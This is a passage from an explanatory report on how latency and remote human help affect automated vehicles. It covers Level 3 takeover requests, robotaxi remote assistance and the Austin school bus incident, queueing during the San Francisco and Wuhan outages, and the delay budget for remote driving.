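where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the same calculation as in the earlier stopping examples, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². If the other car is 36 km/h slower, the system has to cope with a time to collision of just under 1.2 seconds. An average driver would still need another second and a half to make a first input.

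A ten-second request can't cover every obstacle. With the same delay and braking rate, a car at 130 km/h would need 121 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 3.4 seconds at that speed. Sensors that detect a stationary vehicle from only 121 metres away would let the car stop in time, but couldn't give the driver ten seconds' notice.

The car must therefore manage without the driver for those ten seconds. If it does, a slow driver does not delay its emergency braking. The driver's delay matters when the car has misjudged what it can handle, or when stopping is dangerous, as it can be in a live motorway lane. A fast response can also cause harm. The driver can override the system at any time, even while it is handling a hazard correctly, and someone who has just looked up from a phone may steer into a car they have not seen.

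### Level 3 cars on sale

Few drivers have received such a request. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022. The system gives drivers ten seconds to take over. At first it worked only up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant motorway traffic jams, but an update in 2025 raised the limit to 95 km/h. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, reportedly because demand was weak and the equipment expensive, and focused on more capable driver assistance instead. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, had reportedly shelved its own Level 3 system in 2025.

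By contrast, China's government approved two Level 3 models in December 2025 for use on designated roads, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and one from Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

The low speeds make a late takeover less dangerous. Given the regulation's delay and braking rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs only about 21 metres to stop, so it can usually wait for the driver at a standstill. The low speeds also make the system harder to sell, since one that works only in slow traffic saves most drivers little effort.

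A carmaker that retreats from Level 3 to driver assistance does not have to build a car that can manage alone for ten seconds. But the driver must again watch the road the whole time, even though the car may do almost all of the driving.

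## Giving advice from a distance

A driverless taxi has no driver on board to take over, so its software sends questions to a remote assistant, who may be in another state or on another continent. A slow answer usually only delays the taxi, but a wrong one can be more serious, as in an incident with a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

Until February 2026, companies had published only general descriptions of this work. That month, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent detailed questions to seven of them. In their replies, which begin with Interiano (2026), *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, the companies leave out a good deal but explain how the process works.

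### How a request works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains the company's remote assistance with the example of a taxi that reaches roadworks with oddly placed cones, where the software can't determine which lane is closed. The taxi sends a question about the cones to an assistant, who sees live pictures from the outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the software has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video to see what just happened.

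The assistant might mark a lane as closed or ask the taxi to use a particular lane. In the most complicated cases, the assistant proposes a path. The taxi compares the reply with what its sensors currently show, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. Waymo's letter to Markey links to a video in which a taxi held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the taxi reversed to make room and followed a second suggestion to merge.

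Other companies have the vehicle propose the plan. When a Motional taxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends the assistant a description of the situation and its plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage. At May Mobility, assistants approve manoeuvres that may go beyond what the company has cleared the vehicle to do by itself.

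In these cases a vehicle does wait for a person's permission, but only to start a manoeuvre, usually from a standstill. According to Motional's letter, most of its requests come from vehicles that are stationary or moving very slowly. None of the companies describes a vehicle that needs approval to brake.

According to Waymo, its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before an assistant replies, because the traffic clears or the software gets a better view. The vehicles also send some requests as an extra check when the software could confidently proceed.

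### Where the seconds go

Waymo defines latency as the time a piece of information takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. The median one-way latency is about 150 ms for its US centres and 250 ms for those abroad. This excludes the time it takes to assign the request to an assistant, and for the assistant to look and reply. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but gives no more exact number.

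The table below follows one request that takes about five seconds. The network delays are Waymo's medians, applied in both directions, and the other times are assumptions.

| Step | US centre | Centre abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Video and question travel to the centre | 0.15 s | 0.25 s |
| Software assigns the request to an assistant | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Assistant looks, understands and answers | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
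| Answer travels back | 0.15 s | 0.25 s |
| Vehicle checks the answer and starts to move | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| **Total** | **5.1 s** | **5.3 s** |

The network accounts for 6% of the total delay when advice comes from the US and 9% when it comes from abroad. A faster network could save at most half a second, while a clearer question might save several seconds.

Even a very quick remote assistant would add more delay than the network usually does. Waymo's modelled driver needs at least 0.63 seconds to respond, and a remote assistant also has to read a question and make sense of a street they may never have seen.

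At 30 mph a vehicle covers 68 metres in 5.1 seconds, so remote assistance can't be used to avoid a collision. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't design requests for that purpose.

The wait also makes the assistant's information old. Suppose the assistant checks a crossing as soon as the video appears, spends four seconds on the rest of the scene and then approves a path. By the time the taxi moves, the assistant's view of the crossing is 4.6 seconds old. A child walking at 1.5 metres per second would have moved almost seven metres in that time, roughly the width of two lanes. If the assistant is abroad, the extra network delay adds another 30 centimetres.

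So the vehicle has to check the path again when the answer arrives, wherever the assistant sits. In its letter, Zoox promises that even if an assistant's picture is out of date, its robotaxi will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

### What the companies told Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey had asked for average and worst-case latency, and his staff followed up on the letters by correspondence. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

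| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | None published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | None published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None published | None published |
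| Tesla | None published | None published |

These numbers are hard to compare. Waymo specifies a median, while the other companies may have used a mean or a typical range. Motional's figures suggest that the delay depends heavily on direction, probably because video takes longer to prepare and send than a short reply. The worst cases are presumably one-way too, and it isn't clear whether "worst" means the slowest message ever recorded or the slowest the system allows.

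Markey's office considers some of the delays dangerous. It cites research from 2019 suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving unsafe, but remote driving differs from remote assistance because a person steers by the delayed picture. The office acknowledges that nobody has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous.

Waymo's centres in the Philippines drew the most attention. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing about them in February. According to Changing Lanes, a newsletter, Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable" on safety and national security grounds. The newsletter itself found nothing scandalous in remote assistance, which was not new.

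Waymo replied that the route a signal takes through the network matters much more than physical distance, since its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office cited the higher overseas latency as evidence against this. Both observations are consistent with the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second. At that speed, 1,000 miles adds only 8 ms, while the roughly 11,000 km between San Francisco and Manila adds at least 55 ms. Distance therefore probably accounts for about half of the extra 100 ms, but 100 ms each way is still a small part of an exchange that takes seconds.

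All seven companies refused to say how often their assistants step in. Waymo called the information a trade secret and said that the raw number of requests is "not material" to judging its software, because the vehicles settle most of them alone. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to counting how often an assistant's answer changed what a vehicle did, which Markey also asked for.

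The more often a person's answer changes the vehicle's plan, the more harm a small error rate can do. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. If a person's answer changed the plan once every 1,000 miles, and one such answer in 1,000 was wrong, the fleet would receive about four wrong answers a week. At once every 50 miles, it would receive about 80. Both rates are invented, and nobody outside Waymo can say which is closer without the real figures.

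Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and that the share was about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the software has become much better at passing obstacles. But the share may also have fallen because other kinds of request increased, so the figure doesn't show that Motional's vehicles need less help overall.

### The school bus in Austin

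At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The bus was heading west in the right lane, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The road has two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, with no physical divider.

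An empty Waymo taxi coming toward the bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the taxi's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

The taxi drove on and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus altogether, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

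Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier for a different failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced that problem to an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Vehicles that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off to make room. The company knew of 12 resulting citations. It finished installing a fix on all 3,067 vehicles on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

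By Waymo's account, the software made the mistakes in the autumn cases on its own. In January the software stopped correctly, but the taxi drove on after a person gave it false information. The total number of school-bus violations is of little use for assessing remote assistance, because nobody has published how many involved an assistant.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. Citations depend on someone recording the violation, and many come from cameras on Austin's buses, so incidents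 in cities without such cameras may go uncited.

### Why the assistant's "No" mattered

Network delay is an unlikely explanation. The taxi stopped, three cars went past, and the taxi sent its question, all before the fourth car passed and the assistant replied. The bus was signalling to traffic during this time, so its lights and arms should have been visible even if the video was 150 ms or a full second old. A frozen picture could have misled the assistant, but the NTSB has reported no such fault.

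A slower reply might even have prevented the violation. If the assistant had taken another minute, the children might have boarded and the bus driver might have switched the signals off. The taxi was stopped, there was no emergency, and the law required it to wait.

**A poor view** is more plausible. The stop arms extended towards the middle of the road, so the taxi's cameras should have been able to see them. But the three cars passed between the taxi and the bus and could have hidden them for a moment. Strobing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so an assistant who glances quickly or watches a video that drops frames can miss them. There could also have been glare, because the taxi was facing east on a clear day about half an hour after sunrise. Waymo's assistants can rewind the video, but it isn't known whether this one did.

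**The wording of the question** may have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An assistant would answer "No" if they took the bus for an ordinary one or if they recognised it but missed the lights. "Active signals" could also be taken to mean turn signals. "Are red lights flashing or is a stop arm out?" would be clearer, especially with "I can't tell" as a possible answer.

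The other traffic may have been misleading too. An assistant who sees four drivers pass a bus has some reason to think the bus's signals are off. Waymo also assesses its assistants on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage hasty answers. No evidence has emerged that either factor affected the reply in Austin.

The wrong answer had an effect because of **misplaced deference**. The software had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and send the question, but after the reply, the taxi went ahead while the bus was still in view of its own cameras.

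The companies promise that their vehicles will reject dangerous advice, but this safeguard works best for physical obstacles. If an assistant proposes a path and a cyclist rides into it, the sensors can detect the conflict. But a vehicle sends an assistant a question about a traffic signal when its software can't answer it confidently, so it has no reliable answer of its own to check the reply against.

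The software could still treat the reply as evidence and not as the final word. Suppose it puts the chance that the signals are active at 80%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 17%

A one-in-six chance of illegally passing children as they board is far too high when the alternative is to wait for perhaps half a minute. If a second assistant also answered "No" independently, the chance would fall to about 1%. This would take a few more seconds, an acceptable delay while the taxi is stationary. The estimate is optimistic because the same glare may confuse both assistants.

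All of this is inferred from a short preliminary account. The NTSB has not published how long the assistant took, why they answered "No", what the video showed or how the software weighed the answer. It has not determined the probable cause. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, while Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected 12 to 24.

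Waymo could also have avoided the question. Austin's school district had asked the company in November 2025 to stop operating while the district's buses were on the road, and Waymo refused. Koopman notes that it could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used the buses' online tracking data to keep away from them. A person could make any of these decisions days ahead, as with routes past schools at drop-off time.

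### Advice or control

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants who answer questions but do not monitor vehicles continuously. The vehicle can use or reject their advice. Waymo adds that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's definition of remote assistance.

That description fits what happened in Austin. The assistant didn't steer or accelerate, and the taxi kept control of its own movements. But the taxi had stopped, and it started moving again after the assistant said "No". The audit could establish that this kind of exchange counts as advice, but judging whether the advice is good enough would require figures on how often assistants are wrong.

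Although nobody was hurt, the incident bears out Koopman's point that remote assistants affect safety. His larger concern is accountability. If the company insists that the vehicle is in charge, the assistant bears no responsibility for a bad answer. But Koopman points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the car can't be responsible either, because it isn't a legal person.

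He would hold the manufacturer responsible for any negligent driving while its system is engaged, including when it accepts bad advice. He strongly opposes blaming assistants, who could be punished for a badly designed system. The Austin incident supports his view, because the assistant controlled only a one-word reply, while Waymo chose the wording of the question, the picture the assistant saw and the weight the software gave to the reply.

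Koopman goes further, arguing that a car that asks for help is not really in autonomous mode. This is mostly a dispute about a label, and changing the label would not have improved the answer in Austin.

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who wanted to see the Santa Monica video, argues that worst-case latency matters more than the median. A median of 150 ms means half of all messages take longer, but it doesn't show how much longer. This is important for remote driving and for any vehicle that keeps moving while it waits. It matters little in the Austin case, where the taxi had stopped and a late answer would have been safer than an early one.

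Her argument applies more strongly to the part of the delay that people cause. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is also an average, so some requests could take a minute. A useful disclosure would give the time within which 99% of requests are answered and the longest waits, including those when many vehicles need help at once.

Markey's office draws a broader conclusion from the same latency figures. Many of the vehicles pull over if they lose contact with an assistant, which his office takes as an admission that they rely on timely human help to handle danger. Interiano, however, says Aurora requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Pulling over shows that a vehicle needs the link to complete some trips, but not that it needs the link to avoid a crash, though stopping has its own risks.

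The office also reasonably asked whether the assistant in the Austin incident held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. But the assistant worked in Michigan, at one of the lower-latency centres, so the incident is weak evidence against overseas staff. Knowledge of Texas law would not have helped much either, since the question was whether the signals were on.

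Markey wants federal safety benchmarks before the companies expand further. The case for them is good, but a latency limit alone would have made no difference in Austin, because the Michigan centre would probably have met it. A better benchmark would measure how often assistants give wrong answers. Regulators could require companies to mix recorded scenes with known answers into their assistants' normal work and report a separate error rate for each type of question, including those about school buses, traffic lights and people in the road.

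Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies, but wrote in the same letter that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

### Rules for remote assistants

In spring 2026, Markey's office reported finding no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. Zoox is a partial exception because the NHTSA exemption that lets it demonstrate its vehicles expressly permits remote guidance and sets requirements for training and reporting. Waymo told Markey that it wants Congress to enact a national framework for automated vehicles.

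For now, much depends on state rules and company policy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles sets training requirements for remote operators, and Zoox says it meets them. Nuro reports that the department reviews the company's California-based assistants and adds them to Nuro's permits.

Company rules differ most on driving licences. Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines to hold a Philippine licence, and trains them in local US road rules. A team based entirely in the United States handles crashes and other complex events. Markey's office found that the other six companies require a US licence, apart from a few Motional assistants who can't get one because of a physical disability.

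Koopman wants states to require remote assistants to hold a licence for the type of vehicle they advise, so someone assisting a heavy lorry would need a commercial licence. Aurora asks for only a basic US licence. Koopman also wants assistants to work where courts have jurisdiction over them, ideally in the state where the vehicle drives, and wants companies to record who answered each request. The Michigan assistant would not have met that ideal for a vehicle in Austin, although the company's logs should show who the assistant was.

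The United Kingdom puts the main duty on companies. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles that travel with nobody in charge on board, and makes those operators generally responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on a journey. This is close to what Koopman recommends, since a company can't pass that duty on to whoever answered the call.

The European Union defines the job more narrowly by banning remote operators from driving fully automated vehicles, and national law can add further rules. In France, remote operators need dedicated training and a licence for the vehicles they supervise, according to a French reader's comment on Koopman's essay.

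None of these provisions deals directly with a vehicle that accepts a wrong answer to a badly worded question. The NTSB intends to issue recommendations from its Austin investigation that could be the first to address this problem, but they will not be binding. Koopman lists six earlier recommendations on vehicle automation and related technology, dating back to 2015, for which the NTSB rated the federal government's response unacceptable.

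## When many vehicles ask for help at once

A remote assistant who is available can usually answer a vehicle within seconds. If hundreds of vehicles meet the same problem at once, most of the delay comes from waiting for an assistant to become available.

### Remote assistance as a queue

After answering a request, a Waymo assistant returns to a shared pool and takes the next one from any vehicle in the fleet, rather than looking after a particular group of cars. Call centres work in much the same way, and the same mathematics describes both. The wait depends on how often requests arrive, how long each takes to handle and how many assistants are on duty.

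In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty at any given time. No company discloses how often its vehicles ask for help or how long an assistant spends on each request, so this example assumes one request per vehicle per hour and 30 seconds per request. The fleet would then send 50 requests a minute, which would keep 25 assistants busy on average. With the other 45 free, a vehicle would practically never have to wait.

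Agner Erlang, a Danish mathematician who studied telephone exchanges, published a formula for the chance of waiting in 1917. If c is the number of assistants and a is the average number that the requests keep busy, the formula, now called Erlang C, is

chance of waiting = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X)

where X = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)

The terms before X represent the cases in which at least one assistant is free, and X represents those in which all of them are busy. A vehicle that has to wait will wait h/(c − a) on average, where h is the handling time. Since c − a is the number of spare assistants, halving that number doubles this wait and also makes waiting more likely.

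The table applies the formula to 70 assistants and 3,000 vehicles, with 30 seconds per request.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Assistants busy on average | Chance of waiting | Average wait for those who wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | Practically zero | 0.7 s |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5% | 1.5 s |
| 2.4 | 60 | 15% | 3 s |
| 2.6 | 65 | 44% | 6 s |
| 2.76 | 69 | 86% | 30 s |
| 3 | All 70, with work for 75 | 100% | Keeps growing |

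Doubling each vehicle's requests from one an hour to two makes almost no difference. At three an hour, however, requests arrive at 150 a minute and the assistants can finish only 140, so the backlog grows by about 10 a minute.

In practice the backlog would grow more and more slowly, because a taxi that has stopped to wait doesn't run into new situations that require help. If every waiting taxi stands still, the backlog levels off at about 130 taxis, each waiting just under a minute. If the requests are also harder and take a minute each, the assistants can finish only 70 a minute, and the backlog levels off at about 1,500 taxis, half the fleet, each waiting about 22 minutes.

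Erlang C also assumes that any assistant can answer any request. At Waymo, the software matches each request with someone certified for that type, according to the company's letter to Markey, so the 70 assistants don't form a single pool. Smaller pools have longer waits. If 60 of the 70 assistants are busy on average, splitting the 70 into two equal groups that can't help each other raises the chance of waiting from 15% to 28% and doubles the average wait to six seconds.

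Waymo's vehicles resolve most requests themselves before an assistant answers, which saves work if the vehicle then withdraws the request. This helps when the doubt clears by itself, as when a delivery van moves off, but not when a traffic light has lost power and stays dark.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but occasionally ask an assistant to confirm that they have made the safest choice. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog left some taxis waiting in already congested streets.

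Queueing formulas usually assume that vehicles' requests for help are independent. But in a power cut, every taxi that reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out faces the same problem. A company that staffs its centres for an ordinary Saturday can therefore run out of assistants within minutes.

During a power outage in San Francisco, videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, 2025). Police and fire crews were already directing traffic at junctions across the city (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Waymo paused its service, told its taxis to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Rides resumed on Sunday evening.

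In its account, Waymo doesn't say how many taxis were delayed or for how long. Fast Company counted almost 1,600 long stops, which suggests more than a handful of cases, although some of the stopped taxis may have been stuck in ordinary traffic.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Such checks take little staff time when a fleet is small, but if every doubtful junction is sent to a person, the work grows with every car the company adds. After the power cut, Waymo began giving its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

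Reducing the number of requests makes more sense than hiring enough assistants for the worst day. In the example above, 95 assistants could handle triple the normal load, and fewer than 2% of vehicles would have to wait. A tenfold surge would need 250 assistants just to keep up, and no company is likely to keep that many people idle.

But the checks presumably also prevented some mistakes. Waymo hasn't said how often an assistant told a taxi not to cross, so it's unclear how much safety is lost when the taxis ask less often.

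A company can also reduce the number of vehicles in service. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, calls in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Reducing the number of available robotaxis prevents new trips but doesn't help one already stuck at a junction, so a company has to do it before a queue of requests forms.

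### What may have made the queue worse

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has long worked on automated driving, suggested three explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* before Waymo published its own. He labelled them as speculation. The power cut might have taken down the wireless networks, so the taxis couldn't reach anyone. The assistants might have replied, but the taxis might have rejected every suggestion as unsafe. Or Waymo might have managed the requests badly once there were more than its staff could handle.

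Waymo's later account of a backlog of requests doesn't fit a complete loss of communications, since taxis that couldn't reach anyone would not have created one. The account supports overload as an explanation but doesn't show whether poor management added to it. Smith says he has seen, across the industry, inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, and warns that they can cause "spiraling delays" beyond those from a staff shortage alone.

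Late replies could lengthen the queue of requests. A taxi may ask whether it can cross, wait four minutes and get a reply based on traffic that has since changed. It then has to ask again, and the extra request delays the next reply further.

The order in which assistants answer requests matters too. Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose ten taxis are stuck behind one that has stopped in a junction. If the assistants answer the oldest request first, they may spend several minutes on taxis that can't move. Answering the taxi in the junction first would free all eleven, but the software has to detect that it is blocking the others. Smith suspects this is difficult for systems that treat each vehicle as independent.

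He also says that a vehicle arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. Level 3 relies on a person who is ready to respond, but many taxis in San Francisco were waiting for someone who was busy.

A power cut is unusual but foreseeable. Smith and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that account for lost communications and for overwhelmed assistants and recovery crews. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning for emergencies, but the US Department of Transportation has since disbanded the committee.

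### The stoppage in Wuhan

The largest reported stoppage since then happened in Wuhan, China. Baidu's Apollo Go taxis there began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said that at least 100 vehicles stopped, in a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Baidu had more than 1,000 taxis in the city in late 2024, so this was perhaps a tenth of the fleet.

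Gioino (2026) reports that some of the taxis stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The doors opened, but some people didn't dare to get out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

The passengers then had to wait for help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return, repeats one passenger's account. The screen showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an employee, who blamed a network fault. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that other passengers could not reach customer service for long periods, while the app still showed trips as running normally.

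The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". The Straits Times reported in *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) that neither Baidu nor the government had published details by late July, and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not.

Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published 100 days after the stoppage, states, without naming a source, that the taxis lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were. Experts cited by Internet Info Agency also thought a broken communication link was the likely cause, and the employee's explanation to the passenger suggests the same. This is the most plausible account so far, but nobody with access to the vehicles' logs has publicly confirmed it.

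If this is right, Wuhan and San Francisco need different remedies. More assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco but made little difference in Wuhan, because the taxis couldn't reach them. The taxis there needed to be able to get out of traffic without a connection.

China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles in April, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. It resumed issuing them in July after an industry-wide safety review. By August, some Apollo Go taxis were carrying passengers again in Wuhan's outer districts. The government also proposed a road safety law with specific duties for automated vehicles and their manufacturers, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

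### Stationary taxis and emergency crews

The main collision risk with a waiting taxi is that another driver will hit it. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped taxis, although police reported no injuries. A driver doing 80 km/h who reacts in one second and brakes hard needs almost 60 metres to stop. On an elevated road at night, a stationary car may not be obvious from that far away.

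The more serious danger may be to people nowhere near the taxi, such as anyone relying on the ambulance that got stuck during the San Francisco power cut. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), a summary of a CNN investigation, reports that Austin city leaders said Waymo taxis had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Maxwell doesn't say whether those taxis were waiting for an assistant, so the case shows that a badly placed taxi can obstruct an emergency response, but not that a queue for help put it there.

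Emergency crews lose time even when no taxi is in their way. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers are often called out to stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out at the end of a ride, some of whom were drunk and asleep. Smith describes first responders in San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles.

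Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it has more than halved its emergency calls about passengers. Both may be true, but the main risk is many long stops at once, which a rate per ride doesn't measure. A fleet can go months with few long stops and then have hundreds in one evening, when ambulances and fire engines are busiest.

California now lets police cite the operators of automated vehicles, and Los Angeles officials reportedly support penalties for robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews. Fines would give companies a reason to count and shorten these stops.

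### How many vehicles one person can support

Waymo's figures work out to about 43 vehicles per assistant. This ratio shows that people aren't driving the cars remotely, since 70 people can't steer 3,000 cars, but it is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could answer up to 2.8 requests per vehicle every hour. Human Progress, a website that promotes evidence of technological and social progress, is therefore wrong to take the ratio as proof that the software handles the vast majority of situations alone.

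The best-known published rate of remote interventions comes from Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites an average of one intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles for Cruise's vehicles in San Francisco in 2023. At that rate and 30 seconds per request, Waymo's four million miles a week would have kept an average of 40 to 79 assistants busy, so 70 assistants would not have been enough at the upper end of the range. Waymo presumably needs help less often than Cruise did, and says its requests per mile have fallen considerably over time.

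Hickert and colleagues studied a more demanding job, supervising vehicles as they merge onto a motorway. They used sensor data from August 2018 to simulate a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties. A person had to supervise every merge in which the vehicle could collide with another. Even so, the fleet needed over 99% fewer supervisors than it would have with one in every vehicle, because each merge is brief.

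A merging car can't wait in a queue, so the researchers used a related formula for the chance that no supervisor is free and the car merges unsupervised. They found that sharing supervisors across counties lowers this chance, for the same reason that one pool of 70 assistants works better than two of 35. Reliability improved much more, by a factor of almost 5,000 on average, when connected vehicles shared their plans and made room for each other.

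In an earlier study by two of the same researchers and a colleague, one supervisor for every 47 automated vehicles could cover 99.9999% of merges if 30% of the cars on the road were cooperative automated vehicles, according to Brook-Jones (2023) in *Massachusetts Institute of Technology evaluates methods to enhance safety and reliability*. Without cooperation, coverage fell below 99%. The ratio is close to Waymo's 43 only by coincidence, because a Waymo assistant answers questions and doesn't guard against collisions.

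Both studies show how many people would have to be available, but they don't show whether those people could prevent a crash. A supervisor who connects to a car just before it merges has only seconds to understand the traffic and respond over a network. The results also cover only merging and assume that the vehicles can handle basic tasks such as staying in their lane.

Few rules set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles, partly to limit job losses among taxi drivers, and have since relaxed the requirement. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, so no federal rule limits how many vehicles an assistant may support or how long a vehicle may wait for an answer.

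A fixed ratio of assistants to vehicles would be a crude safeguard. One assistant for every three vehicles is more than needed if each vehicle asks for help once an hour, and it doesn't help if the connection fails. A limit on waiting times would be more useful, provided it also applied on the worst days of the year.

China is preparing a rule aimed more directly at what may have gone wrong in Wuhan. According to Ifeng, a draft mandatory standard completed in June 2026 requires an automated vehicle to handle the situation itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. If the rule works, an unanswered request may still end the trip, but the taxi shouldn't have to sit in a traffic lane until a remote operator is free.

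## Driving from a distance

Sometimes the software can't find a way forward even with a person's advice. Someone then has to go to the vehicle and move it, or drive it over the network. A remote driver steers and brakes using video of where the vehicle was a moment ago, so a delay that hardly affects a remote assistant can send the vehicle off the road.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose someone is remotely driving a car at 30 mph when a pedestrian steps into the street. The pedestrian appears in the camera's next frame. A computer in the car compresses the video, which would otherwise be too large for a mobile network, and sends it. Another computer at the driver's desk decompresses the video, and the screen shows the new frame at its next refresh. The driver notices the pedestrian and presses the brake pedal. The command travels back to the car, where the brakes build up force.

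The table shows how these delays can add up. The camera and screen delays are averages for 30 frames and 60 refreshes a second, and the brake delay is the one assumed earlier for an automated taxi. The other computer and network times are assumptions, chosen to make the total latency 300 ms. The person's time is the minimum in Waymo's model of an attentive driver.

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next camera frame | 17 ms |
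| Compress the video | 40 ms |
| Send it to the remote driver | 80 ms |
| Decompress it | 40 ms |
| Wait for the screen to refresh | 8 ms |
| Person notices and presses the pedal | 630 ms |
| Send the command to the car | 40 ms |
| Brakes build up force | 75 ms |
| **Total** | **930 ms** |

The remote driver accounts for about two-thirds of the total delay, but a driver inside the car would need that time too. Remote driving adds most of the remaining 300 ms. The next table shows how far a car travels in those 300 ms. The last column is calculated for braking at 7 m/s² and an obstacle exactly where the car would have stopped without the extra 300 ms.

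| Speed | Distance in 300 ms | Distance in 930 ms | Impact speed when braking 300 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.2 m | Just under 10 mph |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 12.5 m | 17 mph |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 27.0 m | 25 mph |

### Why a delayed car weaves

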